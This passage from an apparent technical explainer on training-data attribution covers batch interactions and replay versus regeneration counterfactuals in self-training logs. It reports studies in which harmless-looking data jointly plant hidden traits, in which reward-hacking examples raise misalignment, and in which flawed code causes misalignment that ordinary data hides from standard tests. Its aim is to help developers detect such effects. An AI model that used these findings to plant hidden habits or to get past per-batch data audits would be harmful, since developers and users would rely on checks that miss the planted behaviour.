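A developer would have to delete three batches to bring v below 0.65, but would conclude from the Shapley values that deleting one was enough.

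## Behaviours that need more than one batch

In the four-batch log, each batch has less effect when the others are present. Batches can also show *synergy*, where their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the extreme case, neither of two batches has any effect until the model trains on both.

The *second difference* of two batches A and B measures how they interact:

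v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

This is A's effect when B is present minus A's effect when B is absent, and swapping A and B gives the same number. A positive second difference means synergy, a negative one means redundancy, and zero means that the two effects add up. (The pairwise term that Heo and colleagues added to influence functions estimates a similar quantity from gradients.)

If the log holds only these two batches, A's removal effect is its solo effect plus the second difference. Its Shapley value is its solo effect plus half the second difference. The two extreme cases look like this:

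| | Habit needs both batches | Either batch is enough |
|---|---|---|
| v(none), v(A), v(B), v(A and B) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Solo effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Removal effect of each | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second difference | +1 | −1 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although deleting A removes the habit completely in one case and does nothing in the other. Two simpler tests also have gaps, since training on each batch alone misses synergy and leaving out one batch at a time misses redundancy.

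### Interactions in longer logs

With more than two batches, the second difference of a pair depends on which other batches are present. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, apply to training data an average that Grabisch and Roubens devised for cooperative games. This *Shapley interaction index* of batches i and j is

the sum over all S without i or j of |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)! × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)].

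The weights add up to 1, and each size of S gets the same total weight, as in the Shapley value. For two of the four identical batches, the second difference is −0.333 when neither of the other two is present, −0.083 when one is, and −0.033 when both are. The index is the average of these three values, −0.15.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe an alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, which gives more weight to small sets. Here it is −0.2 for each pair. The four solo effects add up to 2.0 and the six pairs subtract 1.2, which leaves the combined effect of 0.8.

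One log can contain both kinds of interaction. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, write v as a formula in which zᵢ is 1 if batch i is in the training set and 0 if it is not. If a behaviour needs batches 1 and 2, then v = z₁z₂. If either is enough, v = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. The number in front of z₁z₂ is the second difference, +1 or −1. They then combine the two cases:

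v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄).

Here the behaviour needs at least one of batches 1 and 2 and at least one of batches 3 and 4. No batch produces it alone, and it remains when any one batch is deleted from the full log. A developer who ran both tests on every batch would therefore clear all four. The interaction index is −2/3 for batches 1 and 2, which can replace each other, and +1/3 for batches 1 and 3, which work together. Deleting two batches at a time would reveal the dependence, because the behaviour disappears when batches 1 and 2 are both gone.

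Testing every pair takes a lot of compute. A second difference also combines four measured values, so if their errors are independent and equal in size, its standard error is twice that of any one of them. Heidari and colleagues instead train on a sample of subsets and fit v with a sum of products, each with one factor per group of data. They tried this on an arithmetic task with 24 groups, in which several groups taught the same step and each question needed three steps in a row. After training on about 0.006% of the possible subsets, one version of their method predicted the results for other subsets with 89% less error than an additive formula.

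They had designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the additive formula explained 58% of the variation between subsets, and their formula explained 67%. Additive scores can therefore be a reasonable first guess, but they would miss a habit that two harmless-looking batches produce together.

### Number lists that teach German only in combination

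In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found such a case with two datasets written by the same model. For the first, they told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. For the second, the model continued similar lists without that instruction, for users with other names or no name. A filter accepted only plain lists of integers, so neither dataset contained a German word.

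They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked the copies everyday questions, such as a request for a short story. Earlier research had demonstrated *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In this experiment, though, copies trained on 5,000 lists written for Michael never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

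The model began answering in German when Clarke and colleagues added lists written for other users. With 100,000 of these contrasting lists, it gave German answers to 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the contrasting lists alone produced no German answers, either with 30,000 lists or in a longer run with a million.

If each set counts as a batch, and v is the percentage of German answers to questions that mention Michael, the verdicts are:

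| Score | Lists for Michael | Contrasting lists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Shapley value | 36 | 36 | 72 |

The second difference is +72 points, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. The removal effects add up to twice the actual effect, because deleting either set alone removes the habit.

"Batch" is a somewhat loose term in these verdicts, because Clarke and colleagues shuffled the two sets together in a single training run. Two consecutive updates might give a different result.

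#### Ruling out simpler explanations

Adding 100,000 lists also makes training longer. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained on the 5,000 lists for Michael for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and still got no German answers. Increasing the number of lists for Michael twentyfold, without any contrasting lists, produced at most 4.0% German answers. These were about as common with names that never appeared in training, so the model had not linked German to Michael.

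The content of the added data mattered too. Replacing all the contrasting lists with general instructions and answers lowered the rate to 0%. Removing the names from every example also gave 0% in all nine versions checked. So the effect depends on a cue that is present in one set and missing from otherwise similar material in the other.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The 72.0% is an average over three runs, and another three runs with the same mixture averaged 76.7%. With a different mixture, however, two independent groups of runs averaged 58.7% and 36.7%.

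#### Other models and other habits

Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, went from 0% to 98.7% in the same kind of experiment. But when Clarke and colleagues gave it far more lists for Michael, it learned the habit without any contrasting data. So whether a behaviour needs two batches can depend on batch size.

Another experiment used names of American birds from a 19th-century book, so no model had written the answers. One set contained names that have since fallen out of use, and the contrasting set contained names that are still current. Qwen trained on 600 outdated names alone answered 8.1% of general questions about society and technology like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 current names raised this to 71.9% when the question came from Michael, the user name attached to the outdated bird names. The true rates are probably lower, because a language model judged the answers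 leniently. A person who checked 220 answers it had flagged in related Gemma runs found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them.

The most worrying experiment involved *reward hacking*, where a model exploits the scoring rule instead of doing the task well. The reward-hacking examples came with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Developers use these prompts so that the model links the behaviour to the request and behaves normally otherwise. The contrasting examples were the untrained model's own answers to other tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt.

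Before training, 4.3% of Qwen's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, for example giving dangerous medical advice. Training on reward-hacking examples alone raised this to 6.7% under the inoculation prompt. A training set of the same size with a fifth as many reward-hacking examples raised it to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%. A developer who replaced most of the bad examples with good ones could therefore have made the model's behaviour under the inoculation prompt worse.

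The same contrasting data can even prevent one behaviour and cause another. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labelled 7, along with other digits that were labelled correctly. The classifier then mistook 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 without the patch for a 7. Adding correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without patches fixed this, but it also made the classifier mistake 60.5% of other digits with the patch for a 7, up from 9.8%. Whether the added examples helped or harmed depends on which mistake the developer chose as the target behaviour.

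### How contrast can create a habit

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression like the four-batch example, but with two parameters instead of one. Let t be the part of the German habit that the model attributes to the task of continuing number lists, and g the part that it attributes to the name Michael.

In the lists for Michael, the task and the name always occur together, so these examples determine only the sum t + g. The contrasting lists contain the task without the name or the habit, so they push t toward 0. With m lists for Michael and k closely matching contrasting lists, training minimises

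m(1 − t − g)² + kt² + at² + cg².

The last two terms are the ridge penalty. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a far more prominent feature of the text than a single name, and a small change in the model is enough to attach the habit to it. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

m(1 − t − g) = cg = (a + k)t,

and solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + k)).

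An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so only g affects the answer. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 lists for Michael and no contrasting lists give a t of 0.96 and a g of 0.03. The model ties nearly all of the habit to number lists, where the habit does not show. Adding 100,000 contrasting lists lowers t to 0.01 and raises g to 0.76. The contrasting lists teach the model nothing about German, but they rule out number lists as the explanation for the habit.

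Measurements of the model's internal activations fit this account. Clarke and colleagues compared trained and untrained copies to see how far training had moved the activations in the direction associated with answering in German. In a copy trained only on lists for Michael, the shift was 100 units for questions that mentioned Michael and 51 for questions with other names. In a copy trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for questions that mentioned Michael. So the lists for Michael had changed the model, even though training on them alone had no effect on its answers.

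The regression predicts that lists for Michael can never produce the habit on their own, however many there are, but Gemma's results contradict this. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

#### When ordinary data only hides the problem

Ordinary data can also make misalignment rarer in answers to standard test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied training data that make a model misbehave on their own. GPT-4o, for example, becomes misaligned on a wide range of subjects after training on computer code with security flaws. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed in helpful chat answers, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, even with flawed code making up 90% of the data.

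Misalignment still appeared when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code. With 20% flawed code in the training mix, 22.3% of these answers were misaligned, and with 90%, 25.0% were. Training on up to 10,000 chat examples in a separate stage after the flawed code also left misalignment that such cues could bring out.

In this case the chat data narrowed the habit, whereas the contrasting number lists were necessary for it. A developer who tested each batch by training on it alone would have discovered the danger with the flawed code but found nothing with the lists for Michael.

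### Random draws that do harm only when shared and repeated

Two factors can also interact when neither is a batch. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, then uses random numbers to choose one. A *seed* is a number that fixes those random numbers so that someone can reproduce a run. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that in vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one seed for a group of prompts gives every prompt the same random draws.

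Liu and Han ran a self-training loop with StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model. In each generation, the current model continued 4,200 passages, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next. They varied whether all prompts shared the same draws and whether the draws came back in every generation. After three generations, they measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique:

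| | Same draws in every generation | New draws in every generation |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts share the draws | 0.152 | 0.955 |
| Each prompt has its own draws | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Sharing alone reduces diversity by 0.044 and repetition alone reduces it by 0.001, but together they reduce it by 0.847. The second difference, which is the loss beyond the sum of the two separate losses, is 0.802, or about 95% of the total.

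The way vLLM picks tokens explains why. It gives every token a random draw and writes the one with the highest ratio of probability to draw. If a token has probability p and its draw is x, its chance of winning against the other tokens is

exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

A token with a probability of 0.2 and a draw of 0.05 is chosen about 82% of the time. Averaged over all possible draws, its chance is exactly 20%, so the output for any single prompt looks normal. But if all prompts share that small draw, the token appears at the same position in many unrelated texts.

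Training on those texts might raise the token's probability to 0.3 in the next model. If the same draw returns, the token now wins about 89% of the time, and training raises its probability again. New draws would usually favour other tokens. If the draws return but each prompt has its own, they favour different tokens for different prompts, so no phrase becomes common enough for training to amplify it.

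The two factors are properties of the random draws, so a developer could not remove either by deleting a batch. A log that records only texts and weight changes would omit the cause. The repeated phrases would appear in the batches, but the sampling procedure could still produce more of them after one batch was removed. Liu and Han's remedy is to give each prompt its own seed.

Changing the seeds afterwards doesn't fully undo the damage. When Liu and Han ran the third-generation model with separate seeds, a phrase that had appeared in every sample under the shared seed still appeared in 46% of samples.

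Each figure in the table comes from a single chain of generations, but repeated runs of the same loop differed by at most 0.017, far less than the interaction. A larger StableLM model showed the same pattern, with diversity of 0.051 when draws were both shared and repeated and at least 0.981 otherwise. The collapse did not occur at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens less random.

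### Later text that exposes earlier text

A behaviour may depend on two pieces of training text that appear at different points in the training log. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, call one such case *assisted memorization*. They inserted real email addresses into encyclopaedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. At regular intervals, they gave the model 25,000 prompts and checked which addresses it wrote out. Some addresses did not appear at the first check after the model had trained on them, but appeared later, after it had trained on other text.

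Borkar and colleagues suspected that the later text resembled the addresses. To test this, they returned to the checkpoint before an address first appeared, removed later text containing the names in the address, and retrained. Of 177 addresses that had surfaced this way, 167 no longer did.

In another test, they replaced all the text between an address's first appearance and the model's first disclosure of it, seven times for each of four addresses. The model still disclosed the address in 10 of the 28 trials (35.7%), so text other than the original could also expose it.

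Fresh text prevented disclosure in the other 64.3% of trials, even though nobody had chosen it to avoid particular names. Some of the 167 addresses in the first test would therefore probably have stayed hidden after any substantial change to the later text. Removing overlapping names seems to have worked better than using fresh text, but the two tests used different addresses and changed the data in different ways.

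The evidence for synergy is also less complete than in the German experiment. Borkar and colleagues confirmed that the model did not produce the addresses before fine-tuning, and they measured the results of training on the earlier text alone and on both texts. But their causal test removed only the later text. Many addresses consist of a first and last name, so a model that had seen the name in later text might sometimes guess the address without having trained on it. Training on the later text alone would show how often that happens.

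Deleting the address itself can expose someone else's data, even though it seems the obvious remedy when the later text contains nothing private. When Borkar and colleagues removed all the addresses that a model had output and retrained it, the new model output some that the first had not. Retraining on unchanged data exposed fewer new addresses, so randomness alone did not explain the result.

### Whether the harmless-looking partner shares the blame

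The contrasting number lists contained no German, and no one inspecting them would have found anything wrong. Yet deleting them removes the habit as completely as deleting the lists for Michael. Still, it seems odd to blame both sets of lists equally. People say that a struck match caused a barn fire and treat the oxygen as a background condition, although the fire needed both.

The but-for test, the NESS test and Halpern and Pearl's definition all count both sets of lists as causes, and each set has a degree of responsibility of 1. If only one set deserves the blame, the reason must come from something other than these tests.

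One possible reason is *normality*. Barns normally contain oxygen, but people don't normally light matches in them. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, a leak that let it in could well count as the cause of a fire. By this standard, number lists from a model without special instructions are a background condition, and lists from a model told to speak German are the cause.

But what counts as normal can depend on what was already in the training data. Suppose the lists for Michael had been there for months without effect, and the German answers began after a developer added the contrasting lists. Adding those lists would then be the unusual event. Self-training makes this standard harder to apply, because the same model writes every batch and the batches may look alike.

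#### Substitutes and specific effects

Batches also differ in how easily something else could have taken their place, and this difference depends less on the story. In the regression with 5,000 lists for Michael and 100,000 contrasting lists, suppose the log divides the contrasting lists into twenty equal batches. Deleting one batch lowers g by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while deleting all twenty lowers it by 73 points. As with the oxygen in a barn, losing a little of this material makes little difference because so much remains.

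Shapley values reflect this too. For simplicity, suppose the habit needs the lists for Michael and any one of the twenty contrasting batches. The lists for Michael then get 20/21 of the total, because they complete the combination in every order except when they come first. Each contrasting batch gets 1/420. But if the log records the contrasting lists as a single batch, each side gets half. So the scores can match the ordinary distinction between a cause and a background condition only when the log is divided in certain ways.

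The two sets also differ in what they determine. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on lists linked to five names, each from a copy told to use a different language, and on one shared set of contrasting lists. When they used names associated with the languages, the model answered each name only in its own language. The contrasting lists helped produce all five habits, but the lists for each name determined which language the model used. Someone trying to find out why the model answered Michael in German should therefore look at the lists for Michael, even though removing either set had the same effect in the original experiment.

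#### Deletion and culpability

Whether a batch is to blame is a separate question from whether a developer should delete it. If the only aim is to remove the habit, deleting either set will work, so the developer can choose based on what else would be lost. Deleting the lists for Michael removes 5,000 examples, while deleting the contrasting lists removes 100,000 that may be useful for other purposes.

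Future training also affects which batch is better to remove. If the lists for Michael remain in the training data, another set of ordinary lists could bring the German habit back, whereas ordinary lists alone have no such habit to attach to his name. The same reasoning favours deleting a private address over deleting the later text that exposed it, since other text can sometimes expose it too. The removal effects in a finished log do not show this difference, because they describe only the batches the model has already trained on.

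Culpability depends on what the people who chose the data could have expected, as does blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense. A developer who added ordinary number lists before anyone knew about this effect would have had little reason to expect harm, even though the lists were a cause of it. Someone who knowingly added lists from a model with a hidden trait would have had more reason to expect it, even if tests on those lists alone had found nothing.

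Evidence also changes what developers can reasonably expect. Clarke and colleagues warn that checking a dataset on its own can miss effects that appear only when it is mixed with similar, harmless data. A developer who knows this can train a test model on a doubtful batch mixed with ordinary examples of the same kind, then look for the behaviour with and without the cues that distinguish the batch.

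## When one batch changes the batches that follow

Every value of v so far is based on the assumption that the batches are fixed texts that a developer can include or leave out. But in a self-training log, the model that wrote batch 3 had already trained on batches 1 and 2, so it might have written a different batch 3 if it had never trained on batch 1.

After removing a batch, we can either train on every later batch exactly as logged (*replay*) or have the altered model write new later batches (*regeneration*). The earlier examples all used replay to define removal effects.

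Rege, who calls regeneration "recollection", proves that the two match on average when the later data do not depend on the model. A fixed dataset always meets this condition, since removing one photograph from a training set does not change the others.

Regeneration also adds randomness, because even the unaltered model would write different batches if the developer reran the loop. Rege therefore compares two averages over everything the model might go on to write, one where the model trains on the batch in question and one where it skips that update. Both start from the log up to and including that batch, so the batch stays in the record even when the model does not learn from it. This matters if later prompts quote earlier outputs.

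### Copied and independent redundancy

In the four-batch example, suppose the developer retrains the model after each round on all the batches so far, and the model's next batch contains the habit whenever θ is above 0. A faulty prompt put the habit into batch 1, and batches 2, 3 and 4 contain it only because batch 1 did.

Under replay, removing batch 1 leaves three carriers and lowers v from 0.8 to 0.75. Under regeneration, the model that writes batch 2 has θ = 0, so batch 2 is clean, as are batches 3 and 4, and the final v is 0. Batch 1 therefore has an effect of 0.05 under replay and 0.8 under regeneration. In a log of n such batches, the regeneration effect is n² times the replay effect.

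Now suppose instead that a reward favouring the habit put it into each of the same four batches separately, as OpenAI's reward did with "goblin". If the developer removes batch 1 and reruns the loop, the reward still puts the habit into the other three.

| Source of the habit in batches 2 to 4 | Replay effect of batch 1 | Regeneration effect of batch 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from batch 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
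| Put there separately by the reward | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The batches and the final weights are the same in both rows, so no score calculated from v(S) can distinguish the two cases. If the habit arose independently in each batch, it is overdetermined, as described earlier. If the habit in the later batches came from batch 1, none of them would have had it without batch 1.

Regeneration effects also can't be read as shares of a total. In the copied case, removing batch 2, 3 or 4 lowers v by only 0.05, because batch 1 has already given the model the habit. The four effects add up to 0.95, but the four batches together raise v by only 0.8.

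A developer can start to tell the two histories apart without any training. If the model had skipped batch 1, the checkpoint from just before batch 1 would have written batch 2. The developer can restore that checkpoint from the log and have it generate new text with batch 2's prompts and filter. If the habit is missing from the new text, batch 2 probably inherited it from batch 1. If the habit is as common as in the logged batch 2, batch 1 contributed little to it. Real cases may fall in between, and testing any batch after the second requires training the altered model.

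### What replay leaves out

Rege shows exactly how the two effects differ. Let c be one possible continuation of the log, meaning one full set of later batches. Q(c) is the probability that the model writes it, and F(c) is the level of the target behaviour after training on it. The expected final level is the sum of Q(c)F(c) over all continuations. Changing the weight on the suspect batch slightly can change both Q and F, so by the product rule the sum changes at the rate

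Σ Q(c)F′(c) + Σ Q′(c)F(c),

where the primes mark rates of change with the batch's weight.

The sum with F′ is the replay effect, averaged over the continuations the model might have written. The sum with Q′ is the future-data term. It is large when the batch makes the model more likely to write batches that lead to a high level of the habit. It is zero if the model has no influence on the later data, or if every continuation leads to the same final level. In the second case, the values of Q′ sum to zero because probabilities always add up to 1.

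Rege proves that replay cannot, in general, determine the future-data term, even for someone who knows the probability of every continuation in the original loop and the exact replay result for each one.

The proof uses a loop with two rounds. Training on batch 1 at its normal weight leaves θ at 0, and changing that weight by ε moves θ to ε. Batch 2 then contains the habit with probability σ(γθ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and γ sets how strongly, and in which direction, the model's writing depends on θ. The final model has the habit exactly when batch 2 does.

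In the original loop θ is 0, so the probability of the habit is 0.5 whatever γ is. Replay gives batch 1 an effect of zero, because only batch 2 affects the final model. Regeneration gives a different effect for each γ. Skipping the update on batch 1 sets θ to −1, so the probability falls to 0.018 if γ is 4, rises to 0.982 if γ is −4, and stays at 0.5 if γ is 0.

The three versions of the loop produce the same logs in the same proportions, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more logs. In all three, the model writes batch 2 with θ at 0, so nobody observes what it would write with θ at −1. To find out, someone has to run that step with θ set to −1.

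### When logs are enough

A developer can determine the regeneration effect from logs in a narrower class of systems, where the model influences later data only through its choice of outputs and the developer knows the probability of each output. Prompts and rewards may depend on the model's earlier outputs, but not on its weights in any other way. A self-training loop qualifies if its prompts come from a fixed list and an outside program scores the answers.

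Rege shows that the altered model's probability of producing a given continuation is then the original model's probability multiplied by

Λ = the product, over the later outputs, of (altered model's probability of the output) / (original model's probability of the output).

The terms for prompts and rewards cancel. Without generating new text, a developer can train the altered model on logged batches, calculate how likely it was to write each logged output, and use Λ to reweight the result.

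The method requires *overlap*, meaning the original model must have had some chance of writing anything the altered model might write. The copied habit violates this condition because a model trained without batch 1 writes clean batches, but the original model never does. The original loop's logs therefore contain no examples of what would have followed without batch 1.

Even with overlap, the theorem describes what could be learned from the full distribution of logs, but a developer usually has only one. The ratio Λ also becomes very large or very small when there are many outputs. If the altered model is 1% less likely to write each of 1,000 logged answers, Λ is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An estimate that averages over many logs would then depend almost entirely on a few unusual ones. Letting the altered model write new batches will often be more practical for language models.

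If the weights affect prompts or rewards in some unknown way, the developer again can't recover the regeneration effect from logs. The problem is milder when a model grades its own answers. Its grades change with its weights, so the simple formula for Λ no longer applies, but the developer can have the altered model regrade the answers.

### A reward with opposite effects

Replay can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size. Rege proves this with a bandit, a simple problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and receives a reward only from the one it chose.

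The learner starts with a 1/4 probability of choosing arm 1. It chooses arm 1, receives a reward of 1, and raises the probability to 1/2. It then makes one more choice and one more update. The target is the final probability of choosing arm 1.

When arm 1 gives a reward, the update adds η/p to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the current probability of choosing arm 1 and η is the learning rate. When the other arm, arm 0, gives a reward, the update subtracts η/(1 − p). Dividing by the probability compensates for arms that the learner rarely tries, so a reward for an unlikely choice causes a larger update.

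The proof works for any second-round learning rate above 1, provided arm 1 always pays and arm 0 nearly always does. The figures below use a rate of 2 and assume that both arms always pay:

| | Final probability of arm 1, with the first update | Without the first update |
|---|---|---|
| Second choice is arm 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Second choice is arm 0 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Average under replay | 0.500 | 0.511 |
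| Average under regeneration | 0.500 | 0.267 |

Replay keeps the second choice fixed. Whichever arm was chosen, skipping the first update slightly raises the final probability of arm 1, so the first reward appears to have lowered it. Under regeneration, the learner makes the second choice again. Without the first update, it chooses arm 1 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the average final probability of arm 1 falls by 0.233.

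A developer trying to discourage arm 1 would keep the first reward if they relied on replay, but delete it if they relied on regeneration. However, a single update in this example can move a probability from 0.5 to 0.982, which rarely happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Small updates and many rounds

With small updates, the two effects come closer together. For the same kind of bandit, Rege assumes that the learner's probabilities stay between c and 1 − c and that the learning rate η is small. If η is constant and m rounds follow the update in question, the gap between the regeneration effect and average replay is at most

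Lm²η²/(16c³),

where L limits how quickly the target changes with the final probability. (Both effects here are rates of change, as in the product rule above.) The replay effect is at most Lη/(4c). Halving the learning rate therefore halves the limit on the replay effect but quarters the limit on the gap.

The guarantee weakens with more rounds. With c = 0.1, η = 0.001 and L = 1, the replay effect can't exceed 0.0025. The limit on the gap is 0.00025 after two rounds, 0.00225 after six and 0.00625 after ten. From the seventh round on, the theorem no longer guarantees that the gap is smaller than the largest possible replay effect. The actual gap could be much smaller, since the limit is a worst-case bound.

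Rege also defines a series of compromises between replay and regeneration. The altered model influences the outputs for the next L rounds. After that, an unaltered model writes them, and the altered model continues to train on them. Setting L to 0 gives replay, and setting L to cover all the remaining rounds gives full regeneration.

In the example with the copied habit, removing batch 1 lowers v by 0.05, 0.133, 0.3 and 0.8 for windows of zero, one, two and three rounds. Each time the unaltered model takes over, it restores the habit, because it has trained on batch 1. The last round accounts for more of the effect than all the earlier rounds combined. Rege's error bound for a short window is the sum of what each omitted round could contribute, so a short window is safe only when those contributions are known to be small.

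### Measurements in reinforcement learning

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimated how much the future-data term matters in practice. They studied online reinforcement learning, where a system repeatedly collects experience with its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) and then updates the policy on that experience. This is the same kind of loop as self-training, but with records of actions and rewards instead of written examples.

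Their method follows the small shift in the parameters, Δ, that results from removing one record. At each update in a later round, the shift changes according to

new Δ = (I − (η/b)H)Δ + BΔ₀.

Here b is the number of records in the update, H is the sum of their Hessians, I is the identity matrix, and Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round, when the policy collects its data. The term with H is the *optimization effect*, which describes how later updates enlarge or shrink the shift when the data stay the same.

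The term with B is the *sampling effect*, and

B = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x)∇log P(x)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the records x in the update, ℓ is the loss and P(x) is the probability of collecting x. It gives more weight to records that the shifted policy would be more likely to collect. Setting B to zero gives an estimate of the replay effect.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions over two consecutive rounds on simulated walking robots called Ant and HalfCheetah. For each of 100 random sets of 4,096 records, they retrained 32 times without that set and collected new experience with the altered policies, so the retraining measured regeneration. They then checked how closely the sets' ranking by summed score matched their ranking by actual effect. For comparison, they included TracIn, which compares gradients and accounts for neither effect.

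| Score | Rank correlation, Ant | Rank correlation, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the effect was small, but neither version predicted the results well, with correlations of about 0.2. The standard errors were around 0.03, so the test could also have missed a modest improvement.

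The sampling term was also incomplete. Liu and colleagues approximated P(x) using only the policy's probability of taking each action in a given situation. This leaves out changes in how often the altered policy reaches that situation.

The sampling effect seemed to matter more in FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a grid. Liu and colleagues measured the effects of removing single records from it, again over two rounds. The correlation with retraining was 0.687 with the sampling effect and 0.461 without it, but the difference is uncertain because the lower figure has a standard error of 0.161. FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times that of the robot tasks, and its loss had much less curvature to pull a shifted policy back. One would expect a larger gap under those conditions from Rege's analysis.

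### Why the two papers are compatible

Rege's impossibility theorem is compatible with the near-equal scores for the robots. The theorem shows that some loops have identical logs but different regeneration effects, so replay can't be trusted in every case, but it doesn't establish how common such loops are. The robot experiments measured two loops with small updates, and Rege's results predict a small gap for such loops if there are few rounds.

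Besides replay, RL-IF uses the policy's known action probabilities to compute its sampling term. These probabilities are the extra information that makes the regeneration effect recoverable in Rege's narrower class.

The main limitation of the robot experiments is their length. With two rounds, removing data from the first can change only one later set of experience. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the sampling effect relative to the optimization effect after H later rounds:

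e^α · H^α − 1,

where α depends on the learning rate, the size of the gradients and how sensitive the data are to the policy. If α were 0.1, the bound would be 18% after two rounds, 39% after ten and 75% after a hundred. Even this slow growth assumes that the learning rate shrinks from round to round. They leave open the question of when sampling effects become dominant.

A longer experiment could remove the same data, then continue for two, ten or fifty rounds, retraining under both replay and regeneration each time. If the two methods still gave similar results after fifty rounds, replay scores, which take less compute, would be good enough for that kind of loop. If the results diverged, the agreement after two rounds would be weak evidence that replay is accurate over a long training log.

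The gap might grow faster in language models that train on their own text, because a model's habits show up directly in the next round's training data. *Break Step* found a loop that collapsed into repeated phrases within three generations when the same random draws kept recurring. Liu and colleagues used RL-IF to make a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic, but they included only the optimization effect, so their experiment doesn't show how much the sampling effect would have added.

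### Scoring one round at a time

Another way to deal with the feedback is to score each record only by its effect on the update in the round that collected it, as *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does. The round's data are fixed before that update, so replay and regeneration must give the same result for it. In Rege's terms, this method uses a very short window and targets a nearby checkpoint, whereas RL-IF is meant to follow an effect across rounds.

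Hu and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. They warn that if scores ignore a record's influence on later data, errors could compound exponentially over many rounds. They also acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, partly because they measure the similarity of gradients rather than the effect of removing data.

The local scores were still useful. In FrozenLake, the most harmful records tended to be those where the algorithm had wrongly rated an action as better or worse than average. Training that filtered out harmful records in every round matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the environment.

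Training data can have a different effect within one round than it does several rounds later. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Liu and colleagues found records that appeared harmful at first but helped in the long run. Similarly, if a language model shows a bad habit after round 20, scores calculated within that round might identify the examples that strengthened the habit, but they would not show why the model was writing such examples by then.

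### The same data at different stages of training

Replay keeps the text of the later batches the same, but their effects may still change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same example can help a model at one stage of training and harm it at another.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it had to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining the network without "dog" confirmed the pattern.

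Lee and colleagues also removed examples for only a short part of training. Removing an example did the most damage during the stage when their method had estimated that the example's influence would peak.

Similar reversals appeared in Pythia, a family of open language models. Very early in training, learning from tokens that open a bracket or quotation helped the models predict tokens that close one, and vice versa. Soon, as the models learned to tell the two kinds apart, learning from one began to hurt prediction of the other. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small network because it comes from estimated influence rather than from retraining.

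A score that adds up an example's influence over all of training could therefore be close to zero because helpful and harmful effects at different stages cancel out. Removing an early batch could also delay what the model learns, so that a later batch has a different effect because the model is at a different stage, even though the batch's text is unchanged. Rege avoids part of this problem by assigning effects to an *occurrence*, meaning a particular text at a particular point in training. The same paragraph in batches 2 and 12 counts as two occurrences, and one may be to blame when the other is not.

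### Which repair matches which effect

A developer can act on a suspect batch in several ways, and each way corresponds to a different counterfactual. In the four-batch example with the copied habit, they leave θ at the following levels:

| Repair | After removing batch 1 | After removing batch 2 | After removing batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the log without the batch | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
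| Restore the checkpoint before the batch, skip it and continue the loop | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Subtract the batch's logged weight change from the final model | 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.75 |

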